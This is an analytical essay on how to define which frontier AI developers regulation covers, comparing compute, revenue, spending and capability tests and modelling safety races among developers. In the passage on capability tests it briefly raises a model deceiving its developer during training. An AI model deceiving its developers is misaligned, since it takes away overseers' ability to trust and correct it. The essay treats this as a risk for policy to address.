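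Some serious risks don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. A rule that covers the whole company could address these risks, which a rule that applies only to models above a threshold would miss.

Covering companies rather than models also avoids some difficult definitions. To apply a compute threshold, a regulator has to decide whether to count the computing power used for generating artificial training data, for failed experiments, and for training runs that crashed and had to restart. A model that keeps learning while customers use it may have no clear end to its training. California answers some of these questions by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), but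 Ball and Ramakrishnan expect states with similar thresholds to answer the rest differently, so that the same model counts in one state but not in another.

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry most about two objections to regulating only the biggest spenders. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. They reply that courts already know how to treat connected companies as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. The second, more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers far behind the frontier. If many small developers could build a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, the law would miss most of the danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They maintain that the frontier would still need its own rules, because the latest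 models would bring new dangers, and they recommend investing heavily in defences such as more resilient infrastructure.

They estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems, but they do not show that a $1 billion spending test would select the same firms. They also argue that a test based on spending would need updating less often than one based on models, which may be optimistic. Epoch AI found that the cost of training the most expensive models grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year from 2016. A company whose budget grew at that rate would go from $200 million to more than $1 billion in two years, whether or not it had come any closer to the leader.

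### Whom each test gets wrong

Each test would cover some developers it shouldn't and miss some it should, even if every developer reported honestly and none tried to stay below a threshold.

Computing power is a reasonable guide to danger only as long as bigger training runs produce more capable models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of words) and that 37 billion of the model's parameters were active for each token. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, which gives

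6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of the compute that the EU sets as its threshold, and about a thirtieth of California's. In January 2025 it used V3 as the base for R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's leading reasoning model on many tests of mathematics and programming. Both thresholds would have missed R1, one of the most capable models in the world at the time. The European Commission could have designated R1 under Annex XIII, but it would first have had to notice the model.

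The test can also rank one company's models in the wrong order. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier, even though GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had put more effort into training a smaller model to reason. California requires transparency reports only for frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a developer's best model fell below that threshold but a larger, weaker one exceeded it, the developer would have to publish a report only on the weaker model.

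Using more computing power after training has a similar effect. Models that reason at length before answering do better when they have more computing power to answer with, and this doesn't count towards the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and programming and almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations.

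A fixed threshold has the opposite problem over time, because as the frontier advances, it covers more and more models that are no longer unusual. Epoch AI projected about 10 models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. LawAI, commenting on California's policy plans, warned that a threshold could cover too much and too little at once, and that lawmakers would leave out a way to update it unless someone pressed for one. SB 53 includes a yearly review, but the state's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law, although the European Parliament and the member states can object.

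A threshold that moves with the frontier would cover fewer models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. A threshold set at one tenth of the largest training run so far would instead cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But a model dangerous enough to regulate one year would fall outside the rules the next, merely because someone else had built a larger one.

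A company's revenue roughly indicates how widely people use its models, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligent AI, and by 2025 investors had given it about $3 billion. If a company like that trained a model above 10^26 operations, California and New York would treat it as an ordinary frontier developer because it had no revenue. It would not have to publish a safety plan or report on risks from internal use, even though its models would only be used internally. This is a serious gap because the public can't see a model that its developer never releases.

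The revenue test also brings in companies for reasons unrelated to AI. SB 53 counts the gross revenue of the developer and all its affiliates from any source, so a supermarket chain that trained one model above the compute threshold would face the heavier duties immediately, while an independent start-up with the same model might not face them for years. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales jump from $100 million to $2 billion in one year has the lighter duties until the following January.

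A threshold based on research spending would cover a laboratory without customers as soon as it spent, or planned to spend, enough. It would also include work that a threshold based on the operations used to train a single model leaves out. Epoch AI estimated that most of the computing power OpenAI paid for in 2024 went into research and development, and that the final training runs of its released models accounted for only a minority of that. A company's experiments may produce its most dangerous methods even when they never lead to a product.

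But a spending test can cover a company that spends $2 billion on research and produces a mediocre model, while missing a more efficient rival with a better one. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at under $6 million, but outside estimates of the company's total spending vary widely, so it isn't clear whether DeepSeek would have passed a $1 billion threshold. A threshold in dollars is also less likely to cover developers in countries where researchers and electricity cost less.

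Measured capability seems the most direct test, since the law is meant to address models that can do dangerous things. Its main problem is timing, because a regulator can measure a model only once it exists, and some of the dangers that worry Ball and Ramakrishnan, such as a model that deceives its developer, could arise during training. The result also depends on how hard the tester tries. A model that fails a test after a minute of reasoning may pass after an hour, and a harmless model may become dangerous when someone gives it better tools. A capability test would also apply to anyone who passed on a copy of a capable model, including a hobbyist with no means of checking it. Companies would also have a reason to avoid looking for dangerous capabilities if finding them brought the company under the law.

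Designation lets officials use their judgement where a formula fails, for example to add DeepSeek despite its small training run and leave out the supermarket chain. But they can do this only for developers they know about, and the number of users, one of the criteria in Annex XIII, is no help in assessing a model that a company keeps internal. A government could also use designation to single out a company it dislikes. Bullock raises this concern about the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers, which he thinks a president could easily use against one developer. Published criteria and a right to challenge the decision would reduce this risk, and the EU AI Act has both.

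### What the list of systemic banks offers

Banking regulators have combined a formula with official judgement for more than a decade. After the 2008 financial crisis, they wanted the banks whose collapse would damage the world economy to hold extra capital, so they needed a way to identify them. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, scores about 75 of the largest on 13 indicators in five equally weighted groups. For each group, the last column of the table lists what an AI regulator might measure instead.

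| Group | What it measures in banks | Possible equivalent for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | Computing power used for research and training in a year |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms, and securities issued | Companies and public services that rely on the developer's models |
| Lack of substitutes | Payments, custody, underwriting and trading | How long customers would need to switch to another developer |
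| Complexity | Derivatives and assets that are hard to value | How much models do without supervision, and how hard they are to check |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts abroad | Users in other countries and downloads of released weights |

A bank's score on an indicator is its share of the sample's total, measured in hundredths of a percent. A bank with 5% of all exposures scores 500 for size, and since size has a weight of 20%, that adds 100 points to its overall score. A bank with an overall score of 130 or more goes on the list, and higher scores bring larger capital requirements. National supervisors can propose adding a bank that scores below 130, but only in exceptional cases. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, publishes the list every November. The 2024 list had 29 banks.

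Scoring by share avoids a problem with fixed thresholds, which is that the list grows merely because the industry does. Shares always add up to the same total. But this also means the scores would stay the same if every bank became twice as dangerous. That is a weakness for AI, since the leading developers' models may all cross a dangerous threshold within months of each other. A list based on share would also need a fixed minimum, such as a capability level above which a developer is covered whatever its rivals do.

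The Basel Committee deliberately measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. The equivalent for AI would score how capable a developer's models are and how widely people use them, but not how careless the developer is. That seems sensible, because a company can change its habits faster than its size, and inspectors can look for carelessness once a developer is covered. But the banking method has no equivalent for a developer's influence on its rivals' speed, so regulators would have to estimate that separately.

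The banking process is also slow. The November 2024 list used figures from the end of 2023 to set capital requirements that began in January 2026. The leading AI models change much faster, so an AI list would need revising at least every few months, using data that developers now treat as confidential. A combined score would also be harder for a company to predict. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that a developer can apply to itself before training and that outsiders can verify, but a company can hardly know its market share for next year.

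A more serious problem is that averaging can miss the developer with the most dangerous model. Suppose an AI regulator uses five equally weighted indicators, one of which is a test of dangerous capabilities. One developer has 8% of the total on all five and scores 800. Another has 30% of the total on dangerous capabilities but nothing on the other four because it has no customers, so it scores only 600. With a cut-off of 700, the regulator would cover the first developer but not the second. Averaging may suit harms that grow with use, but where any one capable developer could cause a catastrophe, a very high score on dangerous capabilities must be enough by itself to put a developer on the list.

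## Can a small committed group make the other developers safer?

A regulator that lists only a few developers assumes either that the rest are too weak to do serious harm or that they will become safer once the listed ones do. The main formal argument for the second assumption is a 2022 simulation by Cimpeanu and colleagues, in which a few well-connected developers who always take precautions can change how hundreds of others behave.

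### How the simulation works

The simulation extends the two-developer race described earlier to many developers on a network, with the same payoffs. Linked developers race against each other. In a fully linked population of 100, everyone races against everyone else. On a lattice of 1,024, each developer races against its four nearest neighbours on a grid. The third network is scale-free, meaning most developers have very few links while a handful have dozens. The number of developers with k links falls roughly as 1/k³, so developers with 20 links are about an eighth as common as those with 10.

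Cimpeanu and colleagues build scale-free networks of 1,000 developers in two ways, adding one developer at a time. In the first version, each newcomer links to two existing developers and is more likely to pick those with many links. In the second, it picks an existing link at random and connects to the developers at both ends. This creates triangles, so two rivals of the same developer are often rivals of each other, which is called clustering. Developers average four links in both versions. The standard formula for the first version implies that about half the developers have only two links, while the largest hub has around 60.

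Every developer starts with a random strategy, SAFE or UNSAFE, and uses it in all its races. The simulation then repeats three steps:

1. Each developer races against each of its neighbours, and its score is the sum of its payoffs from all those races.
2. The simulation picks one developer at random, A, and one of A's neighbours, B.
3. A copies B's strategy with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(β(f_A − f_B))).

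Here f_A and f_B are the two scores, and β measures how strongly a higher score attracts imitators. If β is 0, A has a 50% chance of copying B, whatever their scores. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes β as crucial to what such models predict. Cimpeanu and colleagues set β to 1, which gives a developer a 99% chance of copying a neighbour whose score is 5 points higher. In a short race the payoffs from a single link can differ by more than 20 points, so developers almost always copy a neighbour with a higher score and almost never copy one with a lower score.

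The scale-free simulations run for 10,000 generations, and the population has 1,000 chances to copy in each generation. Cimpeanu and colleagues repeat the simulations 25 times on each of ten networks and average the results from the end of each run.

The shape of the network affects how safely developers act even before anyone is forced to be safe. Developers on a lattice behave almost exactly like those in a fully linked population, and having eight neighbours instead of four changes very little. On scale-free networks, unsafe play is much less common across most of the dilemma zone, where developers would all gain from safety but end up unsafe. Clustering reduces unsafe play further.

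The improvement is greatest towards the top of the zone, at a p_r of about 0.65 or more, and disappears near the bottom. Cimpeanu and colleagues therefore still recommend regulation in short races. In long races, unequal networks encourage unsafe play. Developers gain from this when the risk is low, but some unsafe play persists at risk levels where developers would be better off playing safe.

### What committed developers change

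Cimpeanu and colleagues then add committed developers, often called zealots in simulation papers, which stay safe whatever their rivals do and however badly they score. The simulation converts developers in order of how many links they have, from the best-connected down through the top 10%. A developer counts as a hub if it has at least a third as many links as the best-connected one, so a network of this size probably has about a dozen hubs.

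| Race and risk | What developers would gain from | Effect of committing the best-connected developers |
|---|---|---|
| Short, p_r = 0.5 | Everyone being safe | Unsafe play falls sharply as the hubs convert, then more slowly, then levels off |
| Short, p_r = 0.1 | Everyone being unsafe | Unsafe play falls much more gradually |
| Long, p_r = 0.3 | Everyone being safe | One committed developer usually converts everyone |
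| Long, p_r = 0.1 | Everyone being unsafe | One committed developer can still suppress most unsafe play |

The order of conversion matters in short races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues convert the same 10% in reverse order, starting with the less connected developers, they don't see the same sharp rise in safety. The gain therefore depends much more on which developers are committed than on how many.

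In long races, one committed developer (0.1% of the population) in the position of the largest hub is usually enough to convert the others to safety. A badly chosen rule could therefore do real damage by the model's own measure, developers' payoffs. At a p_r of 0.1 in the long race, two unsafe developers each earn about 1.16 a round and two safe ones each earn about 1.01, so converting everyone would reduce developers' earnings by about 13%. Cimpeanu and colleagues warn that innovation is very easy to stifle in these conditions. As in the basic game, though, this measure leaves out the public.

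Mistakes by the regulator do less harm in the short race. If a regulator commits the hubs to safety when the risk is actually low, most of the other developers still carry on at full speed. Cimpeanu and colleagues see this as a reason to target hubs when nobody knows how large the risk is.

### Why other developers copy a hub

The paper reports these patterns without showing the calculations behind them, but the payoffs make the mechanism fairly clear. As in the two-developer example, UNSAFE has a higher payoff than SAFE in any single short race when p_r is 0.5. The payoffs are 75.6 for UNSAFE and 51 for SAFE against a safe rival, and 38.25 and 1.8 against an unsafe one.

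Suppose a committed developer is a hub with 60 links, and half of its neighbours are safe. Its score is 30 × 51 + 30 × 1.8 = 1,584. An unsafe neighbour with two links can score at most 151, so it copies the hub. The hub scores high because it runs 60 races, not because it is safe, and it would have scored even more by being unsafe.

Each neighbour that copies a safe hub adds about 49 points to the hub's score, whereas each neighbour that copies an unsafe hub takes away about 37, because the hub then has to share a prize it used to win outright. Once all 60 neighbours have copied it, a safe hub scores 3,060 and an unsafe one 2,295. When a safe hub races an unsafe one of similar size, the safe hub therefore tends to end up ahead, and the unsafe one copies it. The advantage shrinks as p_r falls and disappears at about 0.33, which fits the finding that unequal networks don't help at the bottom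 of the dilemma zone.

The same mechanism can spread a bad strategy. In the long race with a p_r of 0.3, SAFE scores higher in each individual race: about 1.0 against a safe rival and 2.0 against an unsafe one, compared with 0.7 and 0.9 for UNSAFE. But an unsafe hub with 60 unsafe neighbours scores 54 in total, while a safe developer with two links scores at most 4, so the small developer copies the hub and becomes worse off. A committed developer in the hub's position would score 122, more than any unsafe hub of that size, and would never switch back, which is probably why one committed developer is enough.

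### Taking away the hub's advantage

All of these results depend on adding up each developer's payoffs over its links. Cimpeanu and colleagues also ran a version that divides each developer's score by its number of links, which they interpret as the burden of maintaining those links. In that version, the benefit of unequal networks largely disappeared. Developers behaved much as they did in a fully linked population or on a lattice, and in one part of the long race where unsafe play did harm, they played unsafely more often than in either.

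The paper reports no test of committed developers under this rule, but they would probably have much less influence. In the short race with a p_r of 0.5, a safe hub averages at most 51 per link. An unsafe neighbour with two links, one of them to the hub, averages at least 57, so it has no reason to copy the hub. About half of all developers have only two links.

Which version is more realistic depends on how many prizes there are, which Cimpeanu and colleagues don't discuss. When payoffs add up, a hub with 60 rivals can win 60 separate prizes. This reasonably describes a company that competes in many markets, such as translation, medical imaging and advertising, with different rivals in each. But companies trying to be first to build the same very capable general-purpose model compete for one prize, and having more rivals makes each less likely to win it. Dividing payoffs by the number of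 links comes closer to that situation, so the result gives least support to targeting hubs in the kind of race that worries regulators most.

In the paper's supplement, Cimpeanu and colleagues also tested committed developers in a fully linked population, which has no hubs. They made 10% of the developers committed and counted only the behaviour of the rest, which hardly changed. In the short race with 100 developers and a p_r of 0.5, if all 90 free developers were unsafe, each would score about 4,160 and each committed developer about 620, so nobody would copy the committed ones. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that committed developers might have more influence if imitation were much weaker (a far lower β) or if developers sometimes tried a strategy at random.

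Even on a clustered scale-free network, committing only a few hubs to safety achieves little in a short race. In another test, Cimpeanu and colleagues committed a random tenth of the hubs, probably one or two developers. They either sped up these developers or gave them a subsidy so large that any neighbour comparing scores would copy them. Both measures helped only very slightly. A likely reason is that a neighbour that copies the safe strategy doesn't receive the subsidy. It earns only the ordinary payoffs of a safe developer, so it may soon copy an unsafe rival instead.

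Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude from this test that targeting a very small minority does not remove the conflict entirely. They are more optimistic in their main text, where they write that committing a select few can ease the race "in nearly all cases". Both statements can be true if easing a short race requires committing most of the hubs, but a government that persuaded only one big company to be careful should not expect the result in the main text.

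### How well the model fits the AI industry

Cimpeanu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the real network of AI developers looks like or how long the race will last. They also acknowledge that developers in their model imitate only the rivals they race against, and either always play SAFE or always play UNSAFE. They expect that strategies that respond to rivals would make little difference in short races but might matter in long ones.

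Another problem, which the paper doesn't discuss, is the number of developers. The simulation has about a thousand, while the frontier has perhaps five to ten, nearly all of which compete with one another. That makes the frontier close to a fully linked network, the case in which a committed 10% of developers had hardly any effect. The wider industry, with its start-ups and specialist firms, is probably more like a scale-free network, but the developers that a hub could influence there are mostly those with the least dangerous models.

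Hubs also never lose their links in the simulation, so a committed developer can lose every race for 10,000 generations and still have 60 rivals and 60 sources of income. Real developers can lose market share quickly, as OpenAI did, so a company that slowed down a lot might lose its central position before anyone followed its example.

In the simulation, committed developers never abandon their commitment. This is a strong assumption for a voluntary promise, because managers change and investors want returns. It is more reasonable for a legal duty, at least where the regulator can enforce the duty and the company can't move its work abroad.

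Imitation may also fail to make other developers safer, because a developer can see a rival's products, prices and revenue but not most of its safety work. A developer trying to copy a successful company may buy more chips or hire the same kind of engineer, but leave out the months of testing. A rule requiring large developers to publish their safety practices would let others copy them, but those others would still need a reason to think the practices had contributed to the company's success.

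Real developers also react to their rivals, as did the participants in a recent experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a version of the race in pairs. Han also co-wrote the network simulation. In each round, an unsafe choice moved a participant forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more, but it raised their chance of losing everything if they won or tied. The maximum chance of loss was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

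Participants often chose UNSAFE even when the maximum was 90%. In a comparison planned in advance, Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the rival had just made one. For a participant who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 80% higher after an unsafe move by the rival than after a safe one. Fernández Domingos and Han note that earlier models of AI races often leave out such responses, and cite the network simulation as an example.

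This suggests that a committed developer could also influence its rivals by never making an unsafe move for them to respond to. They may then stay safe even if the committed developer isn't especially successful. But the evidence is indirect, because the experiment had no committed players and no network. Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for the link between rivals' moves only after finding nothing in their planned tests. They warn that the link may not be causal, since each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

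The experiment also gives reason to doubt that developers reliably copy success. Fernández Domingos and Han fitted an imitation model to their data, and the best fit had a β of 0.01 and a 5% chance of trying a strategy at random. At that β, a person copies a neighbour who scored 50 points more only 62% of the time. The two games measure payoffs on different scales, so their β values are not directly comparable, but people clearly behaved less predictably than the simulated developers. Cimpeanu and colleagues thought committed developers might matter in a fully linked population under these same conditions, when developers imitate weakly and sometimes try strategies at random.

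A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found nobody who had run that test, and no independent replication of the network simulation. The closest extension, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), had language models play the race in groups of two to five, with everyone competing against everyone. Adding competitors had no consistent effect, and the pattern varied by model. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated their expected payoffs. The study included no committed players, and Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a review of the field by Han and colleagues, describes existing models of AI development and regulation as incomplete because they neglect the social context.

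### Committed minorities in other settings

Research on how opinions and customs change has produced more encouraging numbers. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) models a population in which everyone starts with opinion B except a few people who are permanently committed to A. At each step, one person voices an opinion to another. A listener who doesn't hold that opinion adds it to the one they have. If the listener already holds it, both people drop any other opinion. Someone who holds both opinions is equally likely to voice either.

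The result depends on whether the committed group exceeds about 10% of the population. In a very large population, everyone ends up with opinion A if the group is just above that threshold, but about 65% of people still hold only opinion B if it is just below. Below the threshold, the time needed for everyone to switch grows exponentially with the size of the population, so a large population would in practice never switch, while above it the time grows only logarithmically. The committed people are scattered at random, and the model behaves similarly on fully linked, random and scale-free networks, so the effect doesn't require hubs.

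Thresholds differ in other models. The review *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) reports a range of 10% to 40% when people differ in how committed they are. In *Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast* (2026), the committed minority must be nearly half of the population under some assumptions but can be much smaller under others.

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on 194 people, whom they recruited online and divided into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. Centola and colleagues then added people instructed to keep using a different name.

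When these committed people made up less than 25% of a group, the new name failed to spread, and on average only 6% of the other participants were using it at the end. At 25% or more, a majority adopted it every time. In one pair of groups, a single extra committed person changed the outcome. As in the model of opinions, there were no hubs, because Centola and colleagues let everyone in a group meet everyone else. They stress that 25% isn't a universal figure, and that their results disagree with models that put the threshold at 10%.

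Neither figure applies to an AI race, because changing a convention and giving up a competitive advantage involve different incentives. In the naming experiment, participants wanted to match their partners. As more of them switched, those who kept using the old name lost money more often, so switching became easier. Xie and colleagues say their model suits situations in which people lose little by changing their minds.

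In a short race with a p_r of 0.5, switching to SAFE always lowers a developer's payoff, by about 36 against an unsafe rival and about 25 against a safe one. The loss shrinks as others become safe, but it never becomes a gain. A fully linked population therefore has no tipping point, and the last unsafe developer would do better than all the rest.

A tipping point does appear once p_r passes about 0.66, because safety then becomes the best response to a safe rival and the race starts to resemble a convention. At a p_r of 0.7, the payoffs imply that SAFE scores higher than UNSAFE in a large, fully linked population only once about 79% of developers are safe. That is over three times the committed share that Centola and colleagues needed. Random experimentation by developers could lower this threshold, and a lower risk would raise it.

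A committed minority could plausibly spread a safety practice that works as a convention, such as a shared format for accident reports. If several large developers use the same format, and customers and insurers come to expect it, another developer gains little by using its own. Holding back a finished model for three months of tests is harder to spread, because any rival that skips the tests can spend those months selling its own model.

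## What is lost when some leading rivals are left out?

No AI company can make its rivals wait while it tests a model. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company pausing alone could lose its place at the frontier and leave the world no safer. A law could make them all wait, but a law that covers every serious competitor is harder to pass and enforce than one that covers a few, and some competitors are abroad. So it matters how much safety is lost when a rule misses one or two of them. Several economists and philosophers have modelled a frontier with a handful of developers, all of whom suffer if any one causes a disaster.

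### More rivals, less safety

The simplest of these models comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which a journal published in 2016. Each of n teams has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster. If no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included, the chance of disaster is

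1 − µ / (e × n)

or zero if that is negative. Skill ranges from 0 to µ, so when µ is small, cutting corners can easily make up for a lack of talent. The number e is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. With µ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five.

Risk rises with the number of teams because a team that cuts corners causes a disaster only if it wins. With more teams, each one is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by cutting corners.

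Armstrong and colleagues found one exception. If each team knows its own skill but not its rivals', only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Extra teams therefore make the race safer when skill matters enough. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams become safer than two once µ, the importance of skill, passes about 3.8, but by then the risk of disaster is only about 5% in either case.

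Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of firms by a different argument. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental work. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and less to safety. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect a net loss if anyone succeeds. Dziuda explains in a summary from UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that stays out would still suffer any catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

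### Why a developer won't wait alone

Gan's model of three frontier developers quantifies the pressure to hurry. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Choosing a smaller share for capability delays the finish, which lengthens exposure to the models already in use but leaves more time for safety research. In Gan's main example, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by nearly two thirds.

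Let V be the net reduction in hazard from one more month of delay, if every developer waits. A racing developer accepts the extra month only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

while a common rule that maximises the developers' combined payoff accepts it whenever V ≥ r.

N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly discount rate, the proportion of its value that a payoff loses when it arrives a month later. κ measures how much a head start improves a developer's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain.

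If one of three developers waits alone, it removes only a third of the hazard that a joint delay would, so V has to be three times as large to justify the same delay. That gives the term Nr. Waiting alone also improves rivals' chance of the prize, which adds the term κ(N − 1)π. Under a common rule, all the developers wait together, so their odds of winning don't change.

In the main example, r is 0.25% a month, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5. With these values, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The racing hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. This is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

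| | Computing power spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| The same, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

The common rule that brings the risk down to 6% comes close to banning capability research for nearly six years. Research still finishes because computing power doubles every six months in the model. A one-year delay for everyone, which governments might find easier to defend, leaves the risk at 47%. Full coverage is therefore worth much less if the rule is mild.

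### Binding one developer, two or all three

If only one developer adopts the 0.06% share, its two rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Gan calculates that this is 27% of what the common rule achieves. Most of the improvement comes from the restrained developer's own models, since the risk would have fallen to about 61% even if its rivals had not reacted.

The proportions are similar when restraint is milder. When one developer limits research to 10% of its computing power, the risk is 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

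Neither Gan nor Armstrong and colleagues report what happens when a rule binds only two of three developers, so the table combines their reported results with extra calculations from their equations. In the first model, µ and e are 1 and a team bound by the rule is completely safe. In the second, a bound developer keeps to the 0.06% share.

| Developers the rule binds, out of three | Chance of disaster, Armstrong and colleagues' model | Chance of catastrophe, Gan's model |
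|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 75% |
| One | 50% | 57% |
| Two | 19% | About 17% |
| All three | 0% | 6% |

In both models, the biggest improvement comes from regulating the second developer. As long as two developers are unregulated, they race each other, but a single unregulated developer has no close rival and can be careful. In Gan's model, it would devote about 4% of its computing power to capability research, compared with 50% in a race, and would still have about an 86% chance of winning the prize.

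In Armstrong and colleagues' model with five teams, a rule that binds one team lowers the risk from 80% to 75%. Binding two lowers it to 66%, three to 50% and four to 23%. On these figures, a rule can miss one rival and keep most of its benefit, but it loses much of that benefit if it misses several.

This result is more hopeful than the usual objection to partial rules suggests, but it depends on strong assumptions. The unregulated developer has to believe that its rivals will stay regulated for years and that no new unregulated competitor will appear. The regulated developers have to accept that it will probably win. In practice, they would lobby to end the rule or would move their work elsewhere, and the unregulated developer would have reason to hurry before they escaped the rule.

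Economists also disagree about whether rivals would slow down at all. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when one firm credibly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's analysis, however, rivals may speed up in response to a small slowdown if the prize is small compared with their existing business.

### Requiring more safety work from everyone

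A regulator could make every developer do more safety research without limiting their speed. When Gan raises each developer's safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk falls from 75% to 54%. Combining the 25% share with a common limit on speed lowers the risk to 4%.

Some of the benefit disappears because developers speed up. When models are safer, each month of waiting prevents less harm, so V falls below the 8.3% hurdle and developers no longer think waiting is worthwhile. In this test they raise their research share from 50% to 75%, which leaves no computing power for customers. Real companies need revenue and would stop well short of that, so the model probably overstates the effect.

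In a related test, safety research becomes 25% more productive. If developers kept to their old pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead they race faster, raising their research share to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. For larger gains in productivity, faster racing also cancels between a quarter and a third of the improvement. In this model, a safety requirement for everyone is still well worth having, but it doesn't replace a limit on speed.

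### How far to trust these numbers

No journal has reviewed Gan's working paper from November 2026. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and says he checked all of its output.

The 18 months and the 75% risk come from an example scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that three racing developers would spend half their computing power on research. The speed and danger of racing are therefore assumptions rather than results. The model calculates how differently the same developers would behave under other rules.

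A common rule remains much safer than racing when Gan changes the main inputs. If the period of fast progress lasts 36 months at full speed, the risk is 75% when racing and 4% under a common rule. If the risk at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. That is a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main example. The racing hurdle also falls, from 8.3% to 1.7% a month.

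Other results vary more with the assumptions. If a head start matters half as much, the risk with three racing developers is 49%. The effect of adding developers depends on whether each one adds its own danger or they all share a fixed total. If each adds its own, individual developers may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan tried, up to five developers. Gan reports the effect of one developer's restraint only for the main example.

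The argument for delay also depends on safety research making progress. If that research achieved nothing, waiting would only lengthen the public's exposure to dangerous models, and developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. The calculation leaves out revenue earned along the way, harm to the public and what people would lose by getting useful AI years later.

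### When a leader can afford to slow down

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share and keeps it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh instead let two developers choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and change it at any time. A safety threshold, the highest model capability that safety researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the more capable of the two developers' models is at or below the threshold. When that model is above it, both developers risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

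Two patterns of behaviour can last. In the first, both developers race at full speed forever. In the second, which Fudenberg and Koh call "pacing", the follower goes at full speed until it catches up, while a leader at the threshold advances only as fast as the threshold does. Once they are level, both move at the threshold's speed and neither creates any risk.

Which pattern lasts depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race from the threshold. There are two cutoffs:

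(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

Here α is the rate at which a developer's profit grows with its own capability, and β is the rate at which that profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0.

Below 0.5, each developer earns more by racing than by sharing the safe pace, so restraint cannot last without outside enforcement. Above 1.0, permanent racing cannot last, because a leader at the threshold gains from slowing for a while even if its rival never does. Between 0.5 and 1.0, either racing or restraint can last, and each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

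The example has an effective hazard of 0.9, between the cutoffs. The leader is at the threshold, slightly ahead of the follower. If the leader races, its expected payoff is 0.3448 per unit of its current profit. If it slows down and the follower keeps racing after catching up, the payoff falls to 0.3396, because the leader loses its lead in exchange for only a brief period of safety. If the follower instead settles into the safe pace, the leader's payoff is about 0.370 by the same formula.

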